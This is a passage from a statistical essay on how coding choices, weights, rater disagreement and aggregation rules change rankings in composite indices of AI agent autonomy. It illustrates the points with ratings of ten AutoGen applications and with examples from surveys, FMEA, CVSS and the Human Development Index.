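| Application | m | h | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System | 5 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 28 |
| Letta, Langflow | 4 | 4 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| GPT-Academic | 4 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 24 |
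| Composio | 3 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Dream Team, h2oGPT | 4 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 23 |
| AutoTx | 5 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 26 |
| GraphRag_Ollama | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

Of the 45 pairs of applications, 30 have the same order under every shared coding, 3 always tie, and the order of the other 12 depends on the coding. AutoTx moves the most, from ninth out of ten with the codes 1, 2 and 4 to third with 1, 5 and 6. It rises because it has no lower ratings, and the second coding puts a much larger gap between the lowest level and the middle one. Dominance orders only 18 pairs. The other 12 of the 30, including Letta and GraphRag_Ollama, have a fixed order only under the assumption of a shared coding.

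The assumption is strong because it implies that moving from a container to the open machine adds exactly as much autonomy as moving from logs to no logs. Cihon and colleagues use the same three words for every dimension, but define each level separately and never claim that the middle level of one dimension matches the middle level of another.

If each dimension may have its own coding, a profile is certain to keep the higher total only if it dominates the other. If two profiles are incomparable, either can get the higher total, because a coding can widen the gap between levels on a dimension where that profile is ahead. For example, if observability is coded 1, 20 and 21 and the other dimensions keep 1, 2 and 3, GraphRag_Ollama leads Letta by 25 to 13. Few people would defend that coding, but it preserves the order of the levels.

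### The same condition in surveys

Economists and psychologists encounter the shared-coding condition when they compare groups of people in surveys, where a shared coding is natural because everyone answers the same question. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2016) states that the order of the answers alone is enough to rank two groups' average happiness if and only if one group's distribution first-order stochastically dominates the other's. This means that, for every level, the share of answers at or above it is at least as large in that group as in the other. When agents are compared, each agent's five ratings take the place of a group's answers.

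*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the condition with an invented survey of how often 100 Marines and 100 college students feel sad. In one version, 40 Marines answer "never" and 30 "always", while only 5 students answer "never" and 20 "always". Most of the other students choose "often". With codes from 1 to 5, the students have the higher average, 3.62 against 2.75. If "always" is coded as 20 instead of 5, the Marines have the higher average, 7.25 against 6.62. Schnuerch and colleagues conclude that comparing averages misrepresents such data, because neither group is sadder across the whole scale.

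Bond and Lang argue that even the safe comparisons can be unreliable, because each answer covers a range of happiness. In one of their examples, 20% of group A are very happy, 60% are pretty happy and 20% are not too happy. The figures for group B are 28%, 53% and 19%, so B is ahead at every level. Assuming that happiness is normally distributed in each group, they estimate that B has a higher mean but also a larger spread, so below the 13th percentile its members are less happy than their counterparts in A. Some order-preserving rescaling of happiness itself would therefore give A the higher average.

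Each level of autonomy also covers a range. AutoGen Studio dominates h2oGPT, but both have the higher rating for actions, and one may be able to do far more than the other with the code it runs. No renumbering of the levels can reverse an order based on dominance between profiles, but the order may differ for the underlying quantities that the levels divide into ranges.

A comparison that survives recoding may still depend on an arbitrary choice of statistic. Stevens lists the median as suitable for ordinal scales. Composio's median rating is "higher" and AutoTx's is "middle", so Composio has the higher median under every shared coding. But the median of five ratings is the third-highest, and AutoTx is ahead on the fourth-highest, which is equally immune to recoding. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, points out that any method that can order all possible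 sets of ratings needs a rule for comparing two sets when each is better on some ratings. Rank-based statistics contain such a rule too, usually without anyone having considered whether it suits the subject.

### Football numbers and raffle tickets

Many statisticians reject the idea that the type of scale should limit the arithmetic. The best-known objection is a story in the psychometrician Frederic Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a machine, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. Shirt numbers are nominal, since they only tell players apart, so by Stevens's standard nobody should average them. A statistician averages them anyway and calculates that a random draw would hardly ever produce such a low mean. The professor protests, but then draws many new samples from the machine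 and finds only two with a mean as low as the first-years'. He concludes that someone tampered with the machine, which is a sensible conclusion even though it rests on averaging nominal numbers.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, accept the statistician's conclusion but deny that it refutes Stevens. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the conclusion is about the machine. They argue that the average measures the machine's bias on an interval scale.

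The same distinction applies to ratings of agents. If one of Cihon and colleagues' three raters had given much higher codes than the others, comparing the raters' averages would have revealed this difference between raters, whatever the steps between levels mean. But a composite index is supposed to describe the autonomy of agents, so its numbers have to represent autonomy, and Lord's story is no reason to think that a sum of level codes does.

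Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that scale type depends on the question being asked and isn't a fixed attribute of the data. In their example, guests at a reception received consecutively numbered raffle tickets as they arrived, and the winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket, using it as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, treating the number as a count. One of the authors, who held ticket 56, used only the order when he concluded that he had arrived too early to win.

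The Autonomy Score of Trumpler and colleagues combines shares of tasks instead of levels. A share such as the consultation rate cannot be renumbered, but it directly measures only consultation. A fall from 0.25 to 0.15 may not add the same amount of autonomy as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, so as a measure of autonomy the rate may be no better than ordinal.

Velleman and Wilkinson also mention the psychologist Norman Anderson's observation that researchers can measure the same process by its duration or its velocity, both valid interval scales, and get different statistical results. The same problem arises in measuring how often agents consult their users. Suppose one agent consults its user every 2 tasks in January and every 10 in February, while another does so every 5 tasks in both months. The first agent averages 6 tasks per consultation and the second 5, so the first seems more autonomous.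 But the first averages 0.3 consultations per task and the second 0.2, which makes the second seem more autonomous. Replacing levels with counts therefore doesn't remove all arbitrary choices.

Velleman and Wilkinson also cite the statistician John Tukey, who argued that a slightly miscalibrated instrument doesn't produce a true interval scale, but that it would be wasteful to keep only the order of its readings. The steps between levels of autonomy may likewise be unequal but similar enough for totals to be useful.

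The AutoGen data partly support this. With the codes 1, 2 and 3, the total separates 33 of the 45 pairs of applications, and 30 of these keep their order under every shared coding. The other three involve AutoTx, which overtakes GPT-Academic only if the upper step is less than half the size of the lower one, and overtakes Letta and Langflow only if it is less than a third. The 12 ties are much more fragile, since 9 of them break if the steps differ at all. Someone confident that the steps are roughly equal, and the same on all dimensions, can therefore rely on the total when it ranks one application above another, but not when it gives them the same score. The ratings don't show whether the steps are equal, so that confidence has to come from knowledge of the levels.

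### The practical defence of averaging

Researchers have averaged ordinal ratings for decades. Stevens himself wrote that banning the practice would probably serve no good purpose, and gave it "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He added that averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson report that Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich (1966) and later authors defended the practice with simulations in which it made little difference, for typical data, whether a scale was ordinal or interval. These defenders also relied on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the individual answers.

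*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed every article in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which are ratings such as those from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the articles that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers assigned to the ratings as quantities. The paper demonstrates that this can produce false differences, hide real ones and even reverse them.

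A reversal can occur when groups differ in spread as well as in average. Suppose people answer "low", "medium" or "high", coded 1, 2 and 3, depending on whether some underlying quantity is below 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. In one group, the quantity is normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Almost everyone answers "high", and the average code is 2.98. In another group, the mean and standard deviation are both 2. Nearly a third of this group falls below 1 and gives a lower answer, while even extremely high values are coded 3. The average code is 2.53, lower than the first group's even though the underlying mean is higher. A regulator who compared the average level of this year's agents with last year's could get the order wrong in the same way if the newer agents were more varied.

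Liddell and Kruschke find that averaging across multiple ordinal measurements "does not solve or even ameliorate" errors of this kind. They recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the underlying quantity together with the thresholds between answers instead of assuming that the codes are evenly spaced. These models need many ratings and must assume a shape for the underlying distribution, the kind of assumption that Bond and Lang dispute.

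The defence based on large samples carries over poorly to a composite index. It concerns tests of whether groups differ, with many respondents in each group, whereas an index ranks individual agents and may have only five ratings for each. Liddell and Kruschke's results also concern groups, so they don't show how often an index will put two agents in the wrong order.

Research on wellbeing suggests that changing the numbers on a scale is most likely to reverse a result when differences are small. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examines whether order-preserving changes to the wellbeing scale can reverse the sign of published results, and finds that highly significant results are far more likely to keep their sign. The same seems to be true of agents. No shared coding puts GraphRag_Ollama ahead of any other application, but the order of the four applications that total 11 depends on the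 coding, except that Dream Team and h2oGPT always tie.

### Multiplying ratings of failures

Engineers ran into these problems long before anyone rated AI agents. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the consequences would be), occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen) and detection (how likely it is to escape notice). The team then multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number, or RPN, and usually deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

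The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values, since most whole numbers in that range are not the product of three ratings. More importantly, the order of the products depends on the numbers attached to the levels. A failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection has an RPN of 30. A failure rated 4, 4 and 2 has an RPN of 32, so it takes priority. If the same levels were numbered from 2 to 11, the products would be 11 × 2 × 4 = 88 and 5 × 5 × 3 = 75, and the first failure would take priority.

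In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and the German carmakers' association VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a lookup table. The team still rates the same three dimensions from 1 to 10, but instead of multiplying the ratings, it looks up their combination in the table, which assigns a high, medium or low priority for action. If the priority is high, the team must either find a way to improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate.

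The table puts most emphasis on severity, then on occurrence and then on detection, and it sometimes reverses the order given by the RPN. A failure rated 9, 4 and 2 on these dimensions has an RPN of only 72 but gets high priority, while one rated 5 on all three has an RPN of 125 and gets low priority. Renumbering the levels would not change any priority, because the table assigns priorities to combinations of levels and does no arithmetic on their numbers. The table's designers still had to decide how severity trades off against the other dimensions, but they did so openly, one cell at a time. A drawback is that the table sorts 1,000 combinations into just three classes and does not rank them within a class.

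### Ranking software vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the industry body FIRST, rates the severity of software security flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst chooses a level on each of several dimensions, and in version 3 a formula turns these levels into a score. For example, the attack vector dimension describes how close an attacker has to get. Its values are 0.85 for an attack over a network, 0.62 from an adjacent network, 0.55 with local access and 0.2 with physical access. The step from local to physical is five times as large as the step from adjacent to local. The formula multiplies the value of the chosen level by those for other dimensions and adds a term for the damage that an attack could cause.

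In *Towards Improving CVSS*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2018) object that the documentation justifies neither the values nor the formula. The levels are ordinal, but CVSS does arithmetic on them as if they were quantities. Unequal steps between levels are no better than equal ones if nobody can explain where they come from. Spring later helped develop an alternative with no score, in which a decision tree leads the analyst to an action, such as postponing a repair or making it immediately.

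FIRST kept the score in version 4.0, released in 2023, but changed how it is derived. The developers sorted about 15 million possible profiles into 270 groups of roughly similar severity, then ranked the groups using experts' comparisons of representative profiles. Experts also decided where in this ranking to place the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical. The developers then spread the groups over the scores available in each class. A group's score therefore mainly reflects its rank. A difference of one point has no fixed meaning, and averaging the scores of several vulnerabilities would have the same problem as before.

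Version 4.0 still uses some arithmetic on levels. Profiles in the same group get slightly different scores depending on how many steps they are below the group's most severe profile, and this count treats the steps on a dimension as equal. The developers intended these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

An autonomy index with five dimensions and three levels for each would have only 243 possible profiles, fewer than the 270 groups in CVSS, so experts could rank every profile without assigning numbers to the levels. They would still have to agree on how the dimensions trade off against each other.

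## What weights do and where they come from

Ranking 243 profiles by hand is laborious, so most makers of an index choose a weight for each dimension and let a formula do the ranking. The most common formula is a weighted sum. If an agent has the ratings x₁, …, x_k, its index is

I(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_kx_k,

where the weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. For the five dimensions of Cihon and colleagues, five weights settle every comparison between profiles. The totals in the table of ten applications give the same order as weights of 0.2 each.

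### Weights as exchange rates

If an agent's rating on dimension i falls by one, its index falls by wᵢ, and a rise of wᵢ/wⱼ on dimension j restores it. The ratio of two weights is therefore the exchange rate between their dimensions. With a weight of 0.4 on human-in-the-loop and 0.2 on orchestration, a two-level rise in orchestration offsets a one-level fall in human-in-the-loop. This rate is the same for every agent, whatever its ratings.

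The formula uses weights only as rates of exchange between dimensions, but index makers often present them as measures of importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a procedure in which experts distribute 100 tokens among the dimensions, giving more to those they consider more important. But people can call a dimension important because they would check it first, or because a failure there would do the most harm, and neither reason implies a rate of exchange. The Autonomy Score of Trumpler and colleagues is easier to judge when its weights are read as rates of exchange. With equal weights, an agent with 20 tasks keeps the same score if it sets itself one more of them and consults its user on one more. A company can consider whether it agrees that these two changes should offset each other.

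When two agents are incomparable, meaning each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension, some positive weights put the first ahead and others put the second ahead. Either agent can be put ahead by giving a weight close enough to 1 to a dimension on which it scores higher. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that a ranking of two alternatives holds for every choice of weights only if the higher-ranked one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension.

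They apply this to the Human Development Index (HDI), in which the United Nations combines a country's health, education and income. In the 2004 data, Australia leads Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland leads Canada by the same margin. Australia scores higher than Sweden on all three dimensions, so no weights can reverse its lead. Ireland falls behind Canada if 0.05 of weight moves to health from each of the other two dimensions. The size of a lead therefore doesn't show how much it depends on the weights. Of all 15,576 pairs of countries, 69.8% keep their order under any weights, but only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten do.

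AutoGen Studio and GPT-Academic differ on two dimensions. Studio never consults its user and GPT-Academic always does, so Studio is two levels higher on human-in-the-loop. GPT-Academic sets no limit on how long its agents interact and Studio does, so GPT-Academic is one level higher on orchestration. Studio's lead is

2 × w(human-in-the-loop) − w(orchestration).

Studio leads exactly when twice the weight on human-in-the-loop exceeds the weight on orchestration. Equal weights meet this condition, but a weight of 0.1 on human-in-the-loop and 0.3 on orchestration does not. If all five weights are drawn at random, with every combination equally likely, human-in-the-loop's share of the combined weight of these two dimensions is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Studio leads if that share is above one third, which happens in two thirds of draws.

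That figure isn't the probability that Studio is the more autonomous application, because nobody has reason to think the right weights come from such a draw. The figure also depends on the coding. With the codes 1, 2 and 4, Studio leads only if 3 × w(human-in-the-loop) exceeds 2 × w(orchestration), which happens in three fifths of draws.

Over all ten applications, the same kind of draw (with the codes 1, 2 and 3 again) puts AutoGen Studio and its twin Sibyl System first 40% of the time, Letta and Langflow first 40% of the time and GPT-Academic first 20% of the time. The other five never come first, because each is dominated by another application. In larger data sets, the choice of weights can affect the ranking even more. *Analysis of data from the Places Rated Almanac* (1987) covers nine variables for 329 metropolitan areas of the United States. According to Decancq and Lugo (2008), in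 *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, the analysis found that 134 cities could each come first under some set of weights and 150 could each come last. Fifty-nine cities could come either first or last, depending on the weights.

### Equal weights are also a choice

Most published indices weight their dimensions equally, usually on the grounds that nobody knows the right weights. Decancq and Lugo quote two economists, Chowdhury and Squire, who call this "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". Decancq and Lugo themselves object that equal weights, like any others, imply specific rates at which a gain in one dimension makes up for a loss in another. In the Human Development Index (HDI), for instance, equal weights implied that a year of life was worth far less money in poor countries than in rich ones.

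Not knowing how much each dimension matters is not enough to justify equal weights, because what counts as equal depends on how someone has grouped the dimensions. Cihon and colleagues sort their five dimensions into two groups, impact (actions and environment) and oversight (the other three). Weighting the five dimensions equally gives oversight 60% of the total, while weighting the two groups equally gives it 50%. In the second case, actions and environment get one quarter each and the oversight dimensions get one sixth each. With these weights, the four applications that tie at 11 no longer all tie. Composio and h2oGPT share the lead among them, followed by Dream Team and then AutoTx.

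Splitting a dimension has a similar effect. Orchestration covers both whether the agents interact in a fixed sequence and whether the interaction has a limit. A more detailed scheme could rate these separately. Suppose each application keeps its old orchestration rating on both new dimensions. With equal weights for the six dimensions, AutoGen Studio and GPT-Academic tie at 15. If the scheme split orchestration into three, GPT-Academic would lead by 18 to 17, even though no rating or stated weight had changed.

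Overlapping dimensions can have the same effect without any split. The middle level of orchestration is a limit on how long agents interact, and the middle level of human-in-the-loop is consulting the user about when to stop. Both concern how a run ends, so an index that adds them partly counts the same thing twice. It is less clear whether correlated dimensions always amount to double counting. Decancq and Lugo point out that a correlation can be an important fact about the cases, which an index should not remove. For agents, there is reason to merge two dimensions or reduce their weights if they overlap by definition, but not if they only tend to go together.

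The exchange rate between two dimensions also depends on their units. In an example from Decancq and Lugo, Ann has a life expectancy of 90 years and an income of $1,000, while Bob has 50 years and $2,000. The index divides each figure by the median in their society and weights the two results equally. When the medians are 80 years and $2,500, Ann scores 0.76 and Bob 0.71. If other people's fortunes decline and the medians drop to 60 years and $1,000, Ann scores 1.25 and Bob 1.42. The ranking reverses, although Ann, Bob and the weights are unchanged, because a year of life now offsets about $17 of income instead of about $31. In general, the exchange rate is the ratio of the weights multiplied by the ratio of the steps on the two scales. Numbering the levels of orchestration 1, 3 and 5 while keeping 1, 2 and 3 for the other dimensions would therefore double the weight of orchestration relative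 to the others.

### Nominal weight and actual influence

Even when the weights express the intended exchange rates, a dimension may have much more or less influence on the ranking than its weight suggests. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who averages each staff member's scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the scores are unrelated and have variances of 7 for publications and 1 for each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance of the average and the others for 11% each. Even if all three have the same variance, correlations between them can make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the average is 0.66 for each of those two and 0.23 for publications, so by this measure teaching counts almost three times as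 much as publications.

To measure influence, Paruolo and colleagues use the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

Sᵢ = Var(E[I | xᵢ]) / Var(I).

For ratings with a few levels, one can compute Sᵢ by grouping the agents by their rating on dimension i and replacing each agent's index with its group's average. Sᵢ is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of the original index. It is 1 if the rating on that dimension determines the index and 0 if all groups have the same average. Paruolo and colleagues interpret it as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold that dimension fixed.

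In the 2008 university ranking of the Times Higher Education Supplement, the teacher–student ratio had a nominal weight of 20% and employers' opinions had 10%, but their correlation ratios were 0.21 and 0.54. When the correlation ratios of all six indicators are rescaled to add up to 1, the figure for the teacher–student ratio is 0.09, less than half its nominal weight. In the 2009 HDI, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but all four indicators had correlation ratios of about 0.8 because they were strongly correlated with one another. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". They also looked for weights that would give each indicator its declared importance, as measured by squared correlations. For four of the five indices they tried, some of the weights would have had to be negative.

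The ten AutoGen applications show both effects, variance and correlation:

| Dimension | Nominal weight | Variance of the ratings | Correlation ratio with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Environment | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Orchestration | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Observability | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Human-in-the-loop varies about four times as much as actions. It would have about four times the influence on the total if the dimensions were unrelated, but it has less because ratings for actions and environment go together. The two applications that can't run code, AutoTx and GraphRag_Ollama, also work in more restricted environments, so a low rating for actions usually comes with a low total. Observability has the same nominal weight as the others but almost no influence. The five applications that keep only logs have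 an average total of 11.2, compared with 11.8 for the five with dashboards or explanations.

Ten applications are a small sample, and GraphRag_Ollama, with its total of 7, accounts for much of the pattern. Without it, the correlation ratio of environment drops from 0.82 to 0.32. A dimension's influence depends on the sample, but the exchange rates in a weighted sum of fixed codes do not. If every application ran code, actions would have no influence, yet an application that lost this ability would still score a full point lower. One level of observability offsets one level of any other dimension, but this does not mean that observability accounts for a fifth of the differences between these applications.

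Attempts to equalise the dimensions' influence can distort the exchange rates between them. A common method is to standardise the ratings by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, which is 0.40 for actions and 0.81 for human-in-the-loop. After standardising, one level of actions would offset about two levels of human-in-the-loop, only because most of these ten developers had left code execution switched on.

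### Sources of weights

One way to set weights is to ask experts. Decancq and Lugo report a study in which 400 German experts used the token method for environmental indicators and gave very consistent answers. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare dimensions two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9, and the weights are calculated from these ratings. Experts judge importance in both methods, so they may not realise what exchange rates their answers imply. One could instead ask them how many levels of orchestration would make up for one level of human-in-the-loop, or have them compare whole profiles, as the developers of CVSS version 4.0 did, and infer the weights from their answers.

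Surveys put such questions to a larger group. In the Maldives, researchers asked households to rank several aspects of living standards and turned the ranks into weights. Ranks alone don't show how much more one aspect matters than the next, so the researchers had to assume equal steps between ranks. Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers around the world to rate the components of the HDI from 0 to 10, and the average weights did not differ significantly from equal weights. Decancq and Lugo favour asking people over deriving weights from data, but warn that the choice of participants can bias the result and that some people end up being assessed by other people's priorities. For an autonomy index, developers and the people who supervise agents may well give different answers.

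Principal component analysis derives weights from the data by finding the weighted sum of the standardised ratings that varies most across the cases. Dimensions that rise and fall together get large weights, and one that tends to fall when they rise gets a negative weight. For the AutoGen applications, the weights (scaled so that their squares add up to 1) are about 0.55 for actions and for environment, 0.37 for orchestration, 0.34 for human-in-the-loop and −0.38 for observability. If a developer removed an application's dashboard and kept only logs, the application would count as less autonomous on this index. The method also produced negative weights for some indicators when it was tried for the Environmental Sustainability Index. Principal component analysis summarises how the cases differ, which gives no reason to accept its exchange rates between dimensions.

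Setting weights by regression requires a separate measure of what the index is meant to capture. Researchers on wellbeing, for example, estimate how strongly income, health and other conditions predict people's satisfaction with their lives, and use the coefficients as weights. Decancq and Lugo object that anyone with a suitable overall measure would not need the index. The objection is weaker if the overall measure takes a lot of work to produce and exists for only a few cases. A panel could judge the overall autonomy of 30 agents in detail, and weights estimated from those judgements could be used to score thousands of others.

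The "benefit of the doubt" version of data envelopment analysis gives each case the weights that maximize its own score, provided that no case would score above 1 with those weights. With the AutoGen ratings, all ten applications score 1. Eight of them reach that score when all the weight is on actions, where they have the highest rating. AutoTx reaches it when all the weight is on human-in-the-loop, and GraphRag_Ollama when all the weight is on observability, because no application in the sample is rated above its 2. To get a ranking, the analyst has to set a minimum weight for each dimension, and the result then depends on the minimum. The method has some appeal for countries, which may deserve credit for pursuing their own priorities, but there is no comparable reason to give an agent favourable weights.

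### How far the choice moves a ranking

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, compare 17 ways of building an index on the same data. They invented ten countries with five indicators: carbon emissions, use of materials, life expectancy, education and income. Two of the countries are deliberately lopsided. Country C is the worst on both environmental indicators, and country I is the best on both but the worst on the other three. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation with the equally weighted average, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

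| Change from the equally weighted average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Weights chosen by the analysts, from 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Equal weights for two groups (environmental and social) instead of five indicators | 0.92 |
| Weights from principal component analysis | 0.55 |
| Most favourable weights for each country | 0.56 |
| Equal weights, but only the worst indicator counts | 0.88 |

da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of less than about 0.1. By that standard, a moderate change of weights alters the ranking about as much as replacing the average with the worst indicator, and so does regrouping the indicators. Only the two methods that take their weights from the data stand well apart from the rest of the table. Principal component analysis ranks country C first, because the environmental indicators run against the social ones and get negative weights,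 so that heavy pollution raises a country's score. The most favourable weights let country I ignore its three worst indicators and share first place with three others. Under the other 15 methods, C is never above sixth place and I never above fifth.

The sizes of these effects depend on how the data for the ten invented countries were constructed, so they are only illustrations. The large changes have a cause that applies more generally, which is that methods that rely only on the data can raise a case's score for something that everyone agrees should lower it.

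### Testing a ranking over a range of weights

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each dimension. Seth and McGillivray (2018) turn such an agreement into a test in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*. As in Sen's approach, a comparison between two agents is robust if every set of weights within the limits ranks them the same way. There are infinitely many such sets, but one needs to check only the corners, which are the most unequal weightings that the limits allow. The difference between two agents' scores is also a weighted sum, so if it has the same sign at every corner, it has that sign for all the weights in between. With three dimensions and limits of 1/6 and 1/2, the six corners assign the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in every possible order.

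If each dimension of the AutoGen applications must have between 10% and 30% of the weight, the set of allowed weights has 30 corners, one for each way of assigning the weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Of the 33 pairs of applications with different totals, 25 keep their order under all allowed weights, including seven incomparable pairs, such as Letta and AutoTx. The other eight pairs all involve GPT-Academic, which has the most lopsided ratings, with the highest possible level on three dimensions and the lowest on human-in-the-loop. It can rank anywhere from first to ninth within these limits. If the limits are 15% and 25%, only GPT-Academic and Composio can still change places.

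The test shifts the argument from exact weights to their limits, which is easier to settle but still a matter of judgement. Seth and McGillivray defend a minimum weight for each dimension so that no single dimension decides everything. They accept equal weights as a starting point if the publisher also reports which comparisons depend on them. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), they found that more than two thirds of countries' improvements on the HDI between 1980 and 2013 did not hold under other weights.

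Comparisons are more robust to changes in the weights when the dimensions are closely associated. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, relate the share of robust comparisons to Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. They also discuss the drawback that when all the dimensions rank the cases alike, and the weights therefore hardly matter, some of the dimensions are redundant.

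### Disagreement between raters

Tests of weights treat the ratings as fixed, although other raters might have chosen different levels. For the AutoGen applications, Cihon and colleagues report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, which they call substantial agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for human-in-the-loop and 0.60 for environment, but only 0.30 for actions. Rating was difficult partly because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an application can do. Similarly, an application in a restricted environment may get wider access by calling other systems.

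The low figure for actions is partly an effect of how kappa works. If P is the share of cases on which two raters agree and Pₑ the share expected by chance, then

kappa = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Eight of the ten published ratings for actions are 3 and two are 2. If individual raters used the levels in the same proportions, they would agree by chance 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed about 78% of the time. For orchestration, where the ratings are more evenly spread, chance agreement is 38%, and the kappa of 0.67 implies about 80% agreement. By this estimate, the raters agreed almost as often on actions as on orchestration. Estimated agreement ranges from about 74% for observability to about 84% for human-in-the-loop.

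Two raters can agree fairly reliably on each of five dimensions and still often disagree on the full profile. If disagreements on different dimensions are independent, the chance that both raters give an application the same five ratings is the product of the five agreement rates, or about 31%.

The effect of rater disagreement on a ranking can be estimated by varying the ratings at random by as much as the raters disagreed and recomputing the index each time. Suppose a new rater differs from the published rating by one level often enough to produce the agreement rates above, which is about 9% of the time for human-in-the-loop, 16% for observability, and in between for the other dimensions. With equal weights, AutoGen Studio would score higher than GPT-Academic about 69% of the time, tie with it about 24% of the time, and otherwise score lower. GraphRag_Ollama would almost always stay last,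 since every other application leads it by at least four points. These figures probably overstate the uncertainty, because the published ratings are a consensus of three people and should be more reliable than those of a single new rater. However, they don't account for any mistake that all three raters made, such as overlooking the same tool.

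## Averages, products and minimums as ways to combine dimensions

Aggregation rules, the formulas or procedures that turn a profile into one number or rank, differ mainly in how much *compensation* they allow, meaning how far a high rating on one dimension can make up for a low rating on another. A weighted sum allows compensation at a fixed rate, so an agent that must ask for approval at every step can make up for this with more freedom elsewhere, at the same rate as an agent that hardly ever asks.

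### From full compensation to none

Many common formulas belong to one family, the power means. For positive ratings x₁, …, x_k and weights that add up to 1, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p(x) = (w₁x₁^p + … + w_kx_k^p)^(1/p).

The weighted power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the product of the ratings, each raised to the power of its weight. It approaches the lowest rating as p goes to −∞ and the highest as p goes to +∞.

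Suppose one agent has ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three equally weighted dimensions, and another has 0.6 on all three:

| Rule | p | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | ∞ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.60 |

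The lopsided agent leads on the arithmetic mean but trails on the geometric mean. The order changes when the power mean's exponent p is about 0.79, fairly close to the arithmetic mean at p = 1.

The exponent p determines how large a gain on one dimension must be to offset a loss on another. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues show that, with equal weights, a small loss on dimension i is offset by a gain on dimension j that is (xⱼ/xᵢ)^(1−p) times as large. If the lopsided agent loses a little on its weakest dimension, an equal gain on a strong one restores its arithmetic mean. Restoring the geometric mean requires a gain nine times as large as the loss, restoring the harmonic mean requires one 81 times as large, and no gain on another dimension can restore the minimum.

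The geometric mean rules out compensation only when a dimension scores 0, which makes the whole product 0. Fourati (2025) faced this problem in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which applies power means to the abilities of AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 58% over ten cognitive domains but scored 0 on storing long-term memories. Fourati replaced zeros with 0.000001, which gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With ten equally weighted domains, a replacement value a thousand times larger would have roughly doubled that to about 31%, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. Fourati also averages the scores over all exponents from −1 to 1 and gets 24%, but this still requires choosing a range of exponents.

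With threshold gates, an agent qualifies for a class only if it reaches a set level on each of certain dimensions. Other ratings can't make up for a miss, and exceeding a threshold earns no extra credit. Gates need no arithmetic on levels, but they treat narrow and wide misses alike. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that a gate must act on the final score. If someone sets a failing rating to 0 and then takes an arithmetic mean, the other ratings can still offset the failure.

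The ten AutoGen applications, with levels coded 1 to 3, show how much the rules differ:

| Application | Sum | Product | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System | 13 | 108 | 2 | 3 |
| Letta, Langflow | 13 | 81 | 1 | 3 |
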